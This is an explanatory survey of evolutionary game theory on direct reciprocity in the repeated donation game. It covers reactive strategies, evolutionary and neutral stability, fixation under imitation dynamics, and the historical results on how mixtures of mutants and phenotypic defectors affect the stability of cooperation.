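# Strategy diversity and the stability of cooperation

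## The repeated donation game and what makes a population stable

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what everyone else does. Cooperation, one of its oldest subjects, means accepting a loss so that someone else benefits. If people copy whoever is doing best, cooperators should become rare. Direct reciprocity is one way cooperation can survive. When the same two individuals meet many times, each can make its help depend on how the other has behaved.

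In most models of direct reciprocity, players imitate others who earn more and occasionally adopt a strategy at random. Modellers call the random choice mutation, by analogy with genetics. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) found in simulations that a moderate amount of mutation raises cooperation. They ask, "Why do random choices augment cooperation?" The result is surprising because mutation ignores how well a strategy performs, so one would expect it mainly to add noise. One might even expect it to help defectors, since random choice keeps producing unconditional helpers whom they can exploit. Understanding the question requires knowing the game, a few strategies for playing it, and what it means for a population to be stable.

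### The game and its repetition

The donation game is a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, where b > c > 0, while defecting costs and gives nothing. Two cooperators therefore earn b − c each, and two defectors earn 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses c and the defector gains b. A player saves c by defecting whatever the other does, so in a single round both defect, although both would earn more if they both cooperated. The ratio c/b measures how hard the dilemma is, from near 0, where cooperating costs little relative to the benefit it gives, to near 1, where mutual cooperation creates almost no surplus. Many papers set b = 1, so that c is itself the cost-to-benefit ratio.

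Repetition changes the incentives only if the players do not know which round is the last. If they know, they defect in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Some models avoid this with a continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows, which gives 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. In others, the game runs forever and each player's score is its average payoff per round. The infinite game is easier to analyze because the opening moves almost never matter. Most of the results below concern the infinite game.

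### Strategies

A strategy for the repeated game can depend on the entire history of play, which makes the set of possible strategies enormous. Much of the theory therefore works with reactive strategies, which depend only on the partner's last move. A reactive strategy is a pair (p, q), where p is the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and q is the probability after the partner defected. A memory-1 strategy depends on both players' last moves, so it has four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first).

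| Strategy | (p, q) | After CC, CD, DC, DD | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | always defects |
| ALLC | (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | always cooperates |
| TFT (tit-for-tat) | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | copies the partner's last move |
| GTFT (generous tit-for-tat) | (1, q) | 1, q, 1, q | as TFT, but forgives a defection with probability q |
| Win-stay lose-shift | none | 1, 0, 0, 1 | repeats its own move after a payoff of b or b − c, otherwise switches |

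Win-stay lose-shift has no (p, q) form because its next move also depends on its own last move. After a mistaken defection, two players using this rule both defect once, get a poor result, and return to cooperating, so they recover in two rounds. The rule does badly against ALLD because it switches back to cooperation every second round and loses c each time. Memory-2 strategies depend on the previous two rounds and require sixteen probabilities. There are 65,536 deterministic ones.

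Papers define GTFT differently. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) uses the name only for q = 1 − c/b, whereas Tkadlec and colleagues use it for any q from 0 to 1. The broader definition is more convenient here because how much a population forgives matters a great deal.

### How often two players cooperate

Let x be the long-run share of rounds in which a player with strategy (p, q) cooperates, and x′ the share for its partner, who plays (p′, q′). The player cooperates with probability q after a defection, and with a probability higher by p − q after a cooperation. The same holds for the partner, so

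$$x = q + (p-q)\,x', \qquad x' = q' + (p'-q')\,x.$$

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, call the difference p − q the degree of reciprocity. Putting the second equation into the first gives the cooperation rate of (p, q) against (p′, q′):

$$C = \frac{q'(p-q)+q}{1-(p-q)(p'-q')}.$$

A player's average payoff is then b times the partner's cooperation rate minus c times its own.

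Suppose a GTFT player with strategy (1, 0.2) meets a less dependable reciprocator with strategy (0.8, 0.1). Their degrees of reciprocity are 0.8 and 0.7, so the denominator is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44. The GTFT player cooperates in 0.28/0.44, or about 64%, of rounds, and its partner in 0.24/0.44, or about 55%. With b = 1 and c = 0.6, the GTFT player earns about 0.16 per round and its partner about 0.31. In the donation game, the player who cooperates more always earns less than its partner, and a player with p = 1 always cooperates at least as often as its partner. GTFT therefore never outscores its partner. It can spread only because GTFT players do well with each other, and whether that is enough depends on which other strategies are in the population.

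The formula gives 0 divided by 0 for two TFT players, because their play depends forever on how they began. If each makes the wrong move 1% of the time, so that both play (0.99, 0.01), the formula gives exactly one half, as it does for any other small error rate. This is because two TFT players take turns defecting after one slip, as Szabó and Fáth describe in their review *Evolutionary games on graphs*. A little forgiveness restores most of the cooperation. Two players with (0.99, 0.3) cooperate in about 97% of rounds. Some modellers keep every probability slightly away from 0 and 1 to avoid undefined cases like that of two error-free TFT players, as Nowak (2026) does in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*.

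### Three strategies and their payoffs

Three strategies are enough to show most of what follows. With b = 1, the average payoff per round of the strategy on the left, against the strategy at the top, is:

| | against ALLD | against GTFT | against ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0 | q | 1 |
| GTFT | −qc | 1 − c | 1 − c |
| ALLC | −c | 1 − c | 1 − c |

GTFT and ALLC have identical entries except in the first column. If nobody defects, a GTFT player never withholds help, so it behaves just like an ALLC player. Against a defector, an ALLC player loses c per round and a GTFT player loses the smaller amount qc.

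The table also shows why the effect of mutation is puzzling. If mutation alone determined the population, a third of the players would use each strategy. With c = 0.7 and q = 0.1, ALLD would then earn the most, about 0.37 per round, compared with about 0.18 for GTFT and about −0.03 for ALLC.

### Equilibrium and stability

A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no other strategy earns more against it than it earns against itself. When everyone plays it, nobody gains by switching alone. In the early 1970s, the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a stricter notion, the evolutionarily stable strategy, which must outperform any sufficiently rare mutant. A resident strategy S does this against a mutant M if S earns more against S than M does, or if they tie there and S earns more against M than M earns against itself. Neutral stability also allows a tie in the last comparison,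 so a sufficiently rare mutant can do as well as the resident but not better.

Among these three strategies, ALLD is evolutionarily stable because the other two get negative payoffs against it. ALLC is not even an equilibrium, because ALLD gets 1 against it, while ALLC gets only 1 − c against itself. GTFT resists ALLD as long as q is below 1 − c, but it is only neutrally stable because it ties with ALLC in every comparison.

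When all possible strategies are allowed, even ALLD is not evolutionarily stable. In a population of defectors, a player who opens with defection and then copies the partner behaves exactly like ALLD and earns the same. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) reviews theoretical results showing that the repeated game has no evolutionarily stable strategy, but infinitely many Nash equilibria and infinitely many neutrally stable strategies. There are so many equilibria because of the Folk theorem. If the game is likely enough to continue, players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs in equilibrium, provided each gets at least what mutual defection would give.

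For reactive strategies one can see directly where the equilibria lie. Against a partner with strategy (p′, q′), a player's payoff bx′ − cx works out as

$$\pi = b\,q' + \left[\,b\,(p'-q') - c\,\right]x.$$

A player's payoff is linear in their own cooperation rate x, whatever rule produces that rate. If the co-player's degree of reciprocity exceeds c/b, the payoff increases with x, and the player does best by cooperating as much as possible. If it is below c/b, the player does best by defecting. GTFT has degree of reciprocity 1 − q, so full cooperation is a best reply to it exactly when q is at most 1 − c/b. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, call strategies that fully cooperate with each other and form a Nash equilibrium "partners". Among reactive strategies, these are the ones with p = 1 and q within this limit. At b = 1 and c = 0.7, a partner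 may forgive at most 30% of defections. The limit is lower when another round is not certain. For continuation probability δ, Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, derive a limit of 1 − c/(δb), which is about 22% at δ = 0.9 with the same b and c.

The same line yields the defecting equilibria, which include ALLD and every other strategy (p, 0) with p no greater than c/b. Players using these other strategies would return some cooperation, but too little to make offering it worthwhile. Both kinds of equilibrium exist for every b greater than c, and as Wolfe and Plotkin point out, equilibrium analysis cannot determine which of them a population will reach. One has to study how the population moves and how long it stays at the equilibrium it reaches.

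### Contests between two strategies

In a very large population without mutation, a strategy grows when it earns more than the average. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, sort contests between two strategies into four types. ALLD dominates ALLC, earning more in every mixture. GTFT and ALLC are neutral, earning the same as each other in every mixture. ALLD and GTFT (with q below 1 − c) are bistable, meaning each earns more than the other when it is common. The fourth type, stable coexistence, does not occur among the three strategies above.

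In a bistable contest the newcomer faces an invasion barrier, the share it must reach before it earns more than the resident. For GTFT entering a population of ALLD with b = 1, setting the two average payoffs equal puts the barrier at

$$\frac{qc}{(1-c)(1-q)}.$$

At c = 0.7 and q = 0.1, this barrier is about 26% of the population. It rises to 58% with q = 0.2 and falls to a little over 2% with q = 0.01. A strict reciprocator can therefore get started among defectors far more easily than a forgiving one, but its strictness greatly reduces its payoff later, when mistakes lead reciprocators to retaliate against each other.

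### Imitation, drift and fixation

Real populations are finite, and chance matters in them. The standard model of change is the pairwise comparison process, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) set out in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*. In the version that Tkadlec and colleagues use, each of N players plays the repeated game with all the others and receives its average payoff. A focal player then gets the chance to revise its strategy. With probability u, the mutation rate, it adopts a strategy at random from the whole set. Otherwise it picks another player at random as a role model and copies that player's strategy with probability

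$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(\pi_F-\pi_R)}},$$

where π<sub>F</sub> is the focal player's own payoff and π<sub>R</sub> the role model's. The selection intensity β sets how much payoffs count. At β = 0 the player tosses a coin. Suppose the focal player earns 0.3 and the role model 0.5. At β = 1 the player switches with probability 0.55, hardly better than the coin, and at β = 10 with probability 0.88. The reverse mistake also happens: at β = 10 a player who earns 0.5 copies one who earns 0.3 about 12% of the time. One can read the process as cultural learning, or as reproduction in which fitter types replace others.

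Without mutation, a finite population of N players that starts with two strategies eventually has only one, which is said to have reached fixation. When the two strategies earn the same payoff, their shares change only by chance, which is called neutral drift. Each player is then equally likely to be the one whose strategy everyone eventually holds, so a single neutral mutant reaches fixation with probability 1/N, and a strategy that starts with i copies does so with probability i/N.

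When payoffs differ, the calculation goes through the number k of mutants present. Let γ<sub>k</sub> be the chance of losing a mutant divided by the chance of gaining one. In the pairwise comparison process this ratio is the exponential of β times the resident's payoff minus the mutant's payoff. The fixation probability of a single mutant is then

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+\gamma_1+\gamma_1\gamma_2+\cdots+\gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_{N-1}}.$$

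If every ratio equals 1, the formula reduces to 1/N. An invasion barrier amounts to a long run of ratios above 1, which makes the products huge and fixation very unlikely.

With N = 100, β = 10, c = 0.7 and q = 0.1, a lone GTFT player takes over a population of ALLD with a probability of roughly one in 225,000, while a lone ALLD player has less than one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> of taking over a population of GTFT. Defectors are far more likely to replace GTFT if ALLC replaces it first. A lone ALLC player takes over the GTFT population with probability one in a hundred, because it earns exactly what the residents earn when there are no defectors, so selection doesn't oppose it. Once everyone plays ALLC, a single ALLD player takes over with a probability above 99.9%.

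The weakness remains even if ALLC is not on the list of strategies. When q can take any value, as in Glynatsi and colleagues' simulations on payoff memory, populations of reciprocators can drift towards greater forgiveness until q exceeds the limit for a stable equilibrium, and defectors return.

These fixation probabilities assume that only two strategies compete at a time. How accurate that assumption is depends on the mutation rate u. If all 100 players revise once per generation, u = 0.0001 introduces one mutant every hundred generations on average, and everyone uses the same strategy for much of the time. At u = 0.01, a new mutant arrives every generation on average, and several strategies are usually present together. A resident strategy that is safe against each mutant alone then faces a mixture of them.

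## Mixtures of mutants can overturn any strategy (1981–2018)

Early work on the stability of cooperation considered one mutant at a time. In 1981, the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton published a study built around a computer tournament. Fourteen submitted strategies and one random strategy played each other in games of 200 moves (Brembs 1996, *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*). TFT won this tournament and a larger second one. Axelrod and Hamilton then asked whether a population of TFT players could resist a newcomer.

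With continuation probability δ, the game reaches round t with probability δ<sup>t−1</sup>, so the expected value of a payoff in that round is δ<sup>t−1</sup> times its size. Two TFT players always cooperate, and each expects a total of (b − c)/(1 − δ). An ALLD player who meets a TFT player gains b in the first round and nothing afterwards. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against TFT gets b, −c, b, −c and so on, for an expected total of (b − δc)/(1 − δ²). Both mutants earn less than the TFT players if δb > c. Axelrod and Hamilton found that when neither of these mutants can do better than TFT, no other single mutant can.

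With b = 1, c = 0.7 and δ = 0.9 (ten rounds on average), a TFT player has an expected payoff of 3.0 against another TFT player. Against TFT, ALLD gets 1.0 and the alternating player about 1.9, but ALLC gets 3.0, the same as the residents. Such ties are why the repeated game has no evolutionarily stable strategy, a result that García and van Veelen credit to Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein (1984). A tie lets a mutant spread only by drift.

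### Two mutants at once

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that ties matter a great deal once a third strategy is present. (A pure strategy is one that never randomizes.)

Brembs gives the example of a population of TFT players with a few who use tit-for-two-tats (TF2T), which retaliates only after two defections in a row. Neither strategy defects first, so the two behave identically until mutation adds a few players of suspicious tit-for-tat (STFT), which opens with a defection and then copies its partner. TFT and STFT take turns defecting, because each copies the other's last move, though Brembs describes them as defecting together. TF2T overlooks the opening defection, so it and STFT both cooperate from the second round on.

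| Payoff to | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT against STFT | −c | b | −c | b |
| TF2T against STFT | −c | b − c | b − c | b − c |
| ALLD against TFT | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| STFT against TFT | b | −c | b | −c |

Compare the first two rows. In round 2, TF2T pays c to cooperate where TFT would retaliate. In round 3 it gets b in return, because STFT copies the cooperation. The same exchange repeats every two rounds, so the advantage of TF2T over TFT when each plays STFT is

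$$-\delta c+\delta^2 b-\delta^3 c+\delta^4 b-\cdots=\frac{\delta(\delta b-c)}{1-\delta^2}.$$

This is positive whenever δb > c. TF2T earns the same as TFT against everyone else in the population, so it earns more on average as long as any STFT players are present. TFT also needs δb > c to resist mutants one at a time, so any game long enough for it to do so is also long enough for this pair of mutants to destabilize it.

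A population of defectors has the same problem, because STFT behaves exactly like ALLD there. When a few TFT players are added, the last two rows of the table apply. STFT loses c in round 2 by returning TFT's opening cooperation, gains b in round 3, and so on. The difference between the rows is again 0, −c, b, −c, so STFT's advantage over ALLD is the same expression under the same condition. With the numbers above, it is about 0.95 per game in both cases.

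No pure strategy can resist every mixture of mutants. Let S be any pure strategy, and let K be a mutant whose opening move is the opposite of S's. S has a fixed response to this opening in round 2. Let J be a copy of S that, only when it meets this opening, makes the opposite response and then defects from round 3 on. J and S behave identically when they play each other or themselves, but K can tell them apart by their moves in round 2. K can therefore cooperate with J and defect against S from round 3 on. At worst, J loses c once, in round 2, and then gets b in every later round, while S gets nothing more. If δb > c, J does better than S against K.

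The construction works whether S cooperates or defects, so mixtures of mutants threaten every resident strategy. But the proof shows only that suitable mutants exist, not how often mutation produces them or how long they must be present to endanger the residents.

### A single invasion and a steady supply

The example also depends on a steady supply of STFT. Among TFT players, STFT earns about 1.9 per game while the residents earn 3.0, so selection removes it. If STFT enters once, at 1% of the population, and each strategy then grows in proportion to its payoff, the ratio of TF2T to TFT rises by only about 0.9% by the time STFT dies out. If mutation instead holds STFT at 1%, the ratio doubles roughly every 220 generations.

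The replacement matters because TF2T is easier to exploit than TFT. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating never provokes TF2T to retaliate and earns about 6.7 per game against it, more than twice what two cooperators earn. The same player would earn only 1.9 against TFT.

Whether a strategy counts as stable therefore depends on the kind of invasion considered. *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* (Kuhn 2025) sets out four stability conditions. The political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak worked out how these conditions are related in the 1990s. All four require the resident strategy S to be a Nash equilibrium, but they differ in what else they require when a mutant M earns as much against S as S earns against itself.

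| Condition | If M ties with S against S | What it guarantees | In the repeated game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod | nothing further | no mutant gains against residents alone | many strategies satisfy it |
| Maynard Smith (evolutionary stability) | S earns more against M than M earns against itself | S eliminates any small group using one strategy | none does |
| Boyd–Lorberbaum | S earns at least as much as M against every third strategy | S survives any small mixed group, under any rule of evolution | none does |
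| Bendor–Swistak (neutral stability) | S earns at least as much against M as M earns against itself | S survives any small mixed group, if strategies grow in proportion to payoff | many strategies satisfy it |

Bendor and Swistak's stability condition is the weakest that still involves mixed invaders. TFT meets it in a long enough game without mistakes, and survives the single invasion at 1% described above. But the condition does little to favour cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that Bendor and Swistak proved a counterpart of the Folk theorem: if the game is likely enough to continue, strategies that are stable in this sense exist at every level of cooperation from none to full.

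### Mistakes can restore stability

Boyd soon found an exception to his own result. TFT and TF2T earn the same payoff only because nobody in a population of the two ever defects. If players sometimes defect by accident, the two strategies behave differently and earn different payoffs, even without another mutant. In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), Boyd showed that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable in such a game if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes make every sequence happen sooner or later, so a mutant that responds differently after any of them earns less against the residents than they earn against each other. A small enough group of mutants can't make up that loss by doing well against each other.

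Plain TFT lacks the required property. Suppose two players use TFT and one defects by mistake. If the other retaliates, the two alternate defections, which is worth (b − δc)/(1 − δ²) to the retaliator from that point on. If the other overlooks the mistake, cooperation resumes and is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ). With the numbers used above, these payoffs are 1.9 and 3.0, so forgiving is better. Boyd found that a modified version of TFT does have the property. ALLD has it too, because if the partner will defect whatever happens, a player who cooperates loses c and gets nothing back, after any history. Mistakes therefore make it possible for both cooperative strategies and ALLD to be stable.

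According to Brembs, Jeffrey Lorberbaum extended the instability proof in 1994 to strategies that randomize. But in 2002 he and his colleagues argued in *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* that the result might be a technicality. The proof needs players whose probability of cooperating can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. If players' dependability is limited, so that every probability lies between e and 1 − e, stable strategies exist again. For small e they found exactly three that remember one round: error-prone versions of ALLD, win-stay lose-shift (which they call Pavlov) and Grudge, which cooperates only after both players cooperated.

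This is less encouraging for cooperation than it looks. Two Grudge players stop cooperating at the first mistake and resume only if both cooperate by mistake in the same round. At e = 0.01, each cooperates in about 1.5% of rounds. Pavlov does sustain cooperation, but in the donation game it needs b > 2c, because cooperating for two rounds, which earns 2(b − c), must earn more than the total of b from defecting once during the two rounds that two Pavlov players need to recover. At c = 0.7 this condition fails, and the only strategies left are those that mostly defect, including ALLD, which is stable for any c.

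### Neutral mutants as stepping stones

Boyd and Lorberbaum's two mutants are present at the same time, but mutants can also arrive one after the other. A neutral mutant can become common through drift and give another mutant an advantage, as STFT did among the TFT players. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion. Their *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) proves that every equilibrium has such a neutral mutant if the game is likely enough to continue. Van Veelen had already found in *Evolution of Strategies in Repeated Games with Discounting* (2007) that there are generally indirect invasions both towards more cooperation and towards less.

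The familiar path out of cooperation runs from TFT through ALLC to ALLD. García and van Veelen give an example of a path into it, which starts with ALLD and uses STFT as the neutral mutant. Once STFT is common enough, a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner can invade. This strategy loses c twice against each ALLD player, but cooperating again in the second round establishes lasting cooperation with STFT.

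How common does the neutral mutant have to be? Among TFT players, ALLD starts to gain once the share of ALLC exceeds

$$1-\frac{c}{\delta b}.$$

This is also the limit on how much a stable population can forgive, which makes sense, because a defector only cares how often its partners forgive on average. Among ALLD players, the strategy that cooperates twice starts to gain once the share of STFT exceeds

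$$\frac{c\,(1-\delta^2)}{\delta\,(b-\delta c)}.$$

A single neutral mutant reaches m copies by drift with probability 1/m. For a population of 100 with b = 1 and δ = 0.9, this gives the following rough odds.

| | TFT population: ALLC share needed | Chance per mutant | ALLD population: STFT share needed | Chance per mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.7 | 22% | 1 in 23 | 40% | 1 in 40 |
| c = 0.3 | 67% | 1 in 67 | 9% | 1 in 9 |

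On these two paths, a population leaves cooperation more easily when cooperating requires a large sacrifice, and leaves defection more easily when the sacrifice is small. Other paths have different thresholds, and the existence proof applies equally to all equilibria. Because paths exist in both directions, predicting where a population will spend most of its time requires the rates at which mutation introduces each strategy, which a stability analysis doesn't include.

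Simulations show cooperation falling and recovering. In an early one by Axelrod, with 20 players who remembered three rounds, cooperation collapsed and reciprocal strategies later restored it, although the runs lasted at most 150 generations. In García and van Veelen's 2018 simulations, players could use rules of any length, and mutation could add, delete or rewire parts of a rule. The simulations started from a population of ALLD, and an algorithm checked whether each strategy that became common was a Nash equilibrium. The populations moved between equilibria with different levels of cooperation, as the theory predicts. García and van Veelen conclude that no equilibrium is fundamentally more stable than the others, and that the level of cooperation depends more on how mutation explores the set of strategies than on how sophisticated the players are.

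A small cost for complicated rules breaks this symmetry in favour of defectors. TFT has to track the partner's last move, which is wasted effort when everyone cooperates. ALLC avoids that cost, so it no longer needs drift to spread among TFT players. STFT is more complicated than ALLD, so it now does slightly worse among defectors. *In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) showed that if players choose the simpler of two rules whenever payoffs are equal, ALLD is the only evolutionarily stable strategy. *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2019) studied small positive costs instead. It found that every group of invaders has to exceed some fixed share to displace ALLD, while none of the more cooperative equilibria is safe from indirect invasion. Average cooperation can still be anywhere from zero to its level without complexity costs, depending on how small the costs are and how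 large the population is.

### How large an invasion a strategy can survive

In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, Bendor and Swistak (1997) gave the strongest early evidence of an asymmetry in favour of cooperation. They used a different measure, the minimal stabilizing frequency, which is the share of the population a strategy needs to hold out against any group of invaders. A lower value means a more robust strategy. In long games, it approaches one half for any strategy that never defects first and always retaliates at once, and no strategy can do better. Less efficient strategies need a larger share, and pure defection needs the largest.

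One kind of invader is enough to see why. Imagine mutants who recognize each other by an unusual sequence of opening moves, cooperate with each other from then on, and defect against everyone else. In a very long game the opening moves hardly count. Let the residents make up a share x of the population and earn r per round among themselves, and suppose residents and mutants end up defecting against each other. The residents then average xr and the mutants (1 − x)(b − c), so the residents hold out only if

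$$x>\frac{b-c}{r+b-c}.$$

Residents who always cooperate with each other have r = b − c and need just over half the population. Residents who earn half as much need two thirds. ALLD players have r = 0, so in the limit of very long games no share is large enough.

Even ordinary TFT players show the effect. With b = 1, their invasion barrier against ALLD is the one given earlier for GTFT, with 1 − δ in place of q. At c = 0.7, it falls from 26% to 2.4% when the average game lengthens from ten rounds to a hundred. Longer games let a smaller group of reciprocators beat defectors, because reciprocators gain more from each other while their loss to each defector stays at c.

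Unlike the existence proofs, this result concerns the size of the invasion a strategy can survive, and it shows a real difference between cooperators and defectors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes two important limits. First, the result holds only for players who make no mistakes. TFT players who sometimes slip don't even satisfy Bendor and Swistak's weak condition, since an arbitrarily small group of more accurate TFT players can displace them. Second, a strategy that can survive one invasion by nearly half the population may still lose ground to a long series of small ones, if the invaders are neutral and their shares add up.

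Mutation produces such a series. The encyclopedia uses win-stay lose-shift to show how little the measure predicts in that case. A fairly small invasion of defectors can overturn this strategy, yet it outlasted TFT in simulations from the early 1990s with a constant flow of mutants. Bendor and Swistak's result suggests that defectors may be more fragile than cooperators, but it therefore could not establish this for populations under continual mutation. Tkadlec and colleagues later found that defectors were more fragile in such populations.

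## Early models in which a mixed population helps reciprocators (1992–2001)

Boyd and Lorberbaum's mixtures of mutants threaten both cooperators and defectors. In the following years, different biologists, working with separate models, found two ways a mixture can favour cooperation. A few strict reciprocators can break up a population of defectors, and a few players who never cooperate can stop reciprocators from becoming too forgiving.

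### Strict reciprocators prepare the way for generous ones

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found the first effect in *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992). They spread 100 reactive strategies at random over the possible values of p and q, keeping every value slightly away from 0 and 1 to allow for mistakes. Each strategy played infinitely long games against all the others, and its share of the population grew or shrank according to its average payoff. They added no new strategies after the start.

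In most runs, the strategies closest to ALLD took over. A random mix of strategies favors defectors because p and q are unrelated. The average partner is as likely to cooperate after a defection as after a cooperation, so a player who cooperates gets nothing extra in return.

The outcome changed if the initial strategies included TFT or something very close to it. Defectors still gained at first by exploiting players who cooperated regardless, and the reciprocators almost disappeared. Once the exploited players were rare, the defectors earned little, while the remaining reciprocators still did well with each other. The reciprocators displaced the defectors, and a more generous strategy close to (1, 1/3) then displaced the reciprocators. *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) quotes Nowak and Sigmund's conclusion that TFT is "the pivot, rather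 than the aim, of an evolution towards cooperation."

Grim repeated the experiment with 121 strategies spaced 0.1 apart, replacing 0 and 1 with 0.01 and 0.99. By generation 250, the strictest reciprocator, (0.99, 0.01), had all but eliminated the defectors. It then gave way to (0.99, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2), and finally (0.99, 0.3), with no further change by generation 12,000.

Strict reciprocators have to come first because forgiving strategies lose more to defectors. Both studies used the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. With these payoffs, (0.99, 0.01) has an invasion barrier of just under 1% in a population of near-defectors, compared with about 6% for (0.99, 0.1) and 29% for (0.99, 0.3). Each strategy in Grim's set had an initial share of 0.8%, so only the strictest reciprocator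 started near its barrier.

Once the defectors have gone, forgiveness raises a player's payoff. Two (0.99, 0.01) players cooperate only half the time and earn 2.25 per round. A lone (0.99, 0.1) player earns about 2.81 against them because its forgiveness soon restores cooperation after a slip, so it can spread however rare it is at first. Further forgiveness adds much less to the payoff. A lone (0.99, 0.2) player earns only about 0.025 more than the (0.99, 0.1) players around it, and the next step adds about 0.005.

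This second stage depends on mistakes. Grim points out that a TFT player that never made a mistake would halt the move towards generosity, because more forgiving players would only tie with it.

The first stage has a weakness that is easy to miss when a model assumes an infinitely large population. In Grim's run, the strictest reciprocator never fell below about half its starting share while the defectors were winning. But (0.99, 0.1) fell to a hundredth of its starting share, (0.99, 0.2) to less than a millionth, and (0.99, 0.3) to less than a trillionth. Grim calculated that (0.99, 0.1) would need a population in the tens of thousands to survive this period, and (0.99, 0.3) one of about a hundred trillion. In any real population, selection would eliminate the most generous strategies long before they became useful. Cooperation could then improve on TFT only if mutation brought them back.

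Grim saw the effect of such losses when he placed the same 121 strategies on a grid of 10,000 players who interacted only with their neighbours. The outcome depended heavily on which strategies survived the first few generations. When generosity emerged, the population usually ended at (0.99, 0.1), although (0.99, 0.2) could replace it if any players were still using that strategy.

Whether TFT appears also depends on luck. Among 100 strategies drawn at random, the probability that at least one has p above 0.95 and q below 0.05 is only about 22%. Nowak and Sigmund drew each population's strategies once, at the start. In a population with mutation, new strategies keep appearing, so strict reciprocators arise among defectors again and again.

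### Defectors who keep reciprocators strict

Nowak and Sigmund's populations stopped at a generous strategy partly because no new strategies could appear. If mutation continues, forgiveness can drift upwards until defectors return. Drift also helped reciprocators in Crowley and Sargent's *Whence tit-for-tat?* (1996), which simulated players with strategies built from two interacting rules. No strategy was evolutionarily stable, but TFT could dominate for a while, particularly in large populations and long games, mainly because of drift among strategies that behaved identically.

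Crowley and Sargent concluded that TFT could matter in nature under several conditions, one of which was that defectors appear with moderate frequency. This makes sense because TFT has no advantage over ALLC when there are no defectors to punish, and when there are too many, TFT players seldom meet and cooperate with each other.

Selection tends to remove defectors from a population of reciprocators, so the population stays mixed only if new defectors keep appearing. One possible source is phenotypic variation, meaning differences in behaviour that are not inherited or imitated. An animal may carry a cooperative strategy but be too weak or short of food to help anyone. Biologists call such individuals phenotypic defectors.

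In *The importance of phenotypic defectors in stabilizing reciprocal altruism*, Sherratt and Roberts (2001) used simulations and mathematical analysis to study two kinds of phenotypic defector. Some individuals could never cooperate, while others temporarily lacked the time, energy or resources to do so. Both kinds readily prevented the repeated collapses of cooperation seen in most earlier simulations. Sherratt and Roberts therefore suggested that the collapses were an artefact of models in which everyone can cooperate. Fishman, Lotem and Stone made a similar argument the same year in *Heterogeneity stabilizes reciprocal altruism interactions*.

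As long as nobody defects, a population of reciprocators can drift towards ALLC unopposed by selection. If the population always contains some phenotypic defectors, who never cooperate, ALLC players immediately earn less than reciprocators because they don't retaliate.

Suppose a share d of the population cannot cooperate and everyone else uses GTFT, with b = 1. A player who switches to ALLC earns the same with other reciprocators, but loses an extra (1 − q)c per round with each partner who cannot cooperate. The average loss across all partners is d(1 − q)c, so ALLC does worse than GTFT whenever d is above zero. In the earlier example of 100 players, with β = 10, c = 0.7 and q = 0.1, a lone ALLC player took over a GTFT population with probability one in a hundred. If one of the hundred players cannot cooperate, that probability falls to roughly one in 8,000.

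Reciprocators do not become completely strict, however, because forgiveness still repairs mistakes. Let a reciprocator fail to return a cooperation with probability ε, so that p = 1 − ε, and let r = p − q be its degree of reciprocity. Being slightly more forgiving increases cooperation with other reciprocators but wastes help on those who cannot return it. The two effects balance when

$$(1-d)\,(r-c)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-r)^2(1+r)} = d\,c.$$

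The fraction on the left is the extra cooperation that a little more forgiveness brings about between two reciprocators, and r − c is what each unit of it is worth to the forgiving player. On the right is the cost of forgiving partners who cannot cooperate. With c = 0.7 and ε = 0.01, solving for q gives:

| Share unable to cooperate (d) | Forgiveness that selection favours (q) | Cooperation rate between reciprocators | Cooperation rate in the whole population |
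|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29% | 97% | 97% |
| 1% | 22% | 96% | 94% |
| 5% | 14% | 93% | 85% |
| 10% | 10% | 91% | 75% |
| 20% | 7% | 88% | 57% |

In the first row, selection raises forgiveness to the point where ALLD earns as much as the reciprocators, so any further drift lets defectors invade. If 1% of players cannot cooperate, forgiveness settles well below that point, and cooperation falls by only about three percentage points. At 10% or 20%, the margin of safety is wider, but cooperation falls much more.

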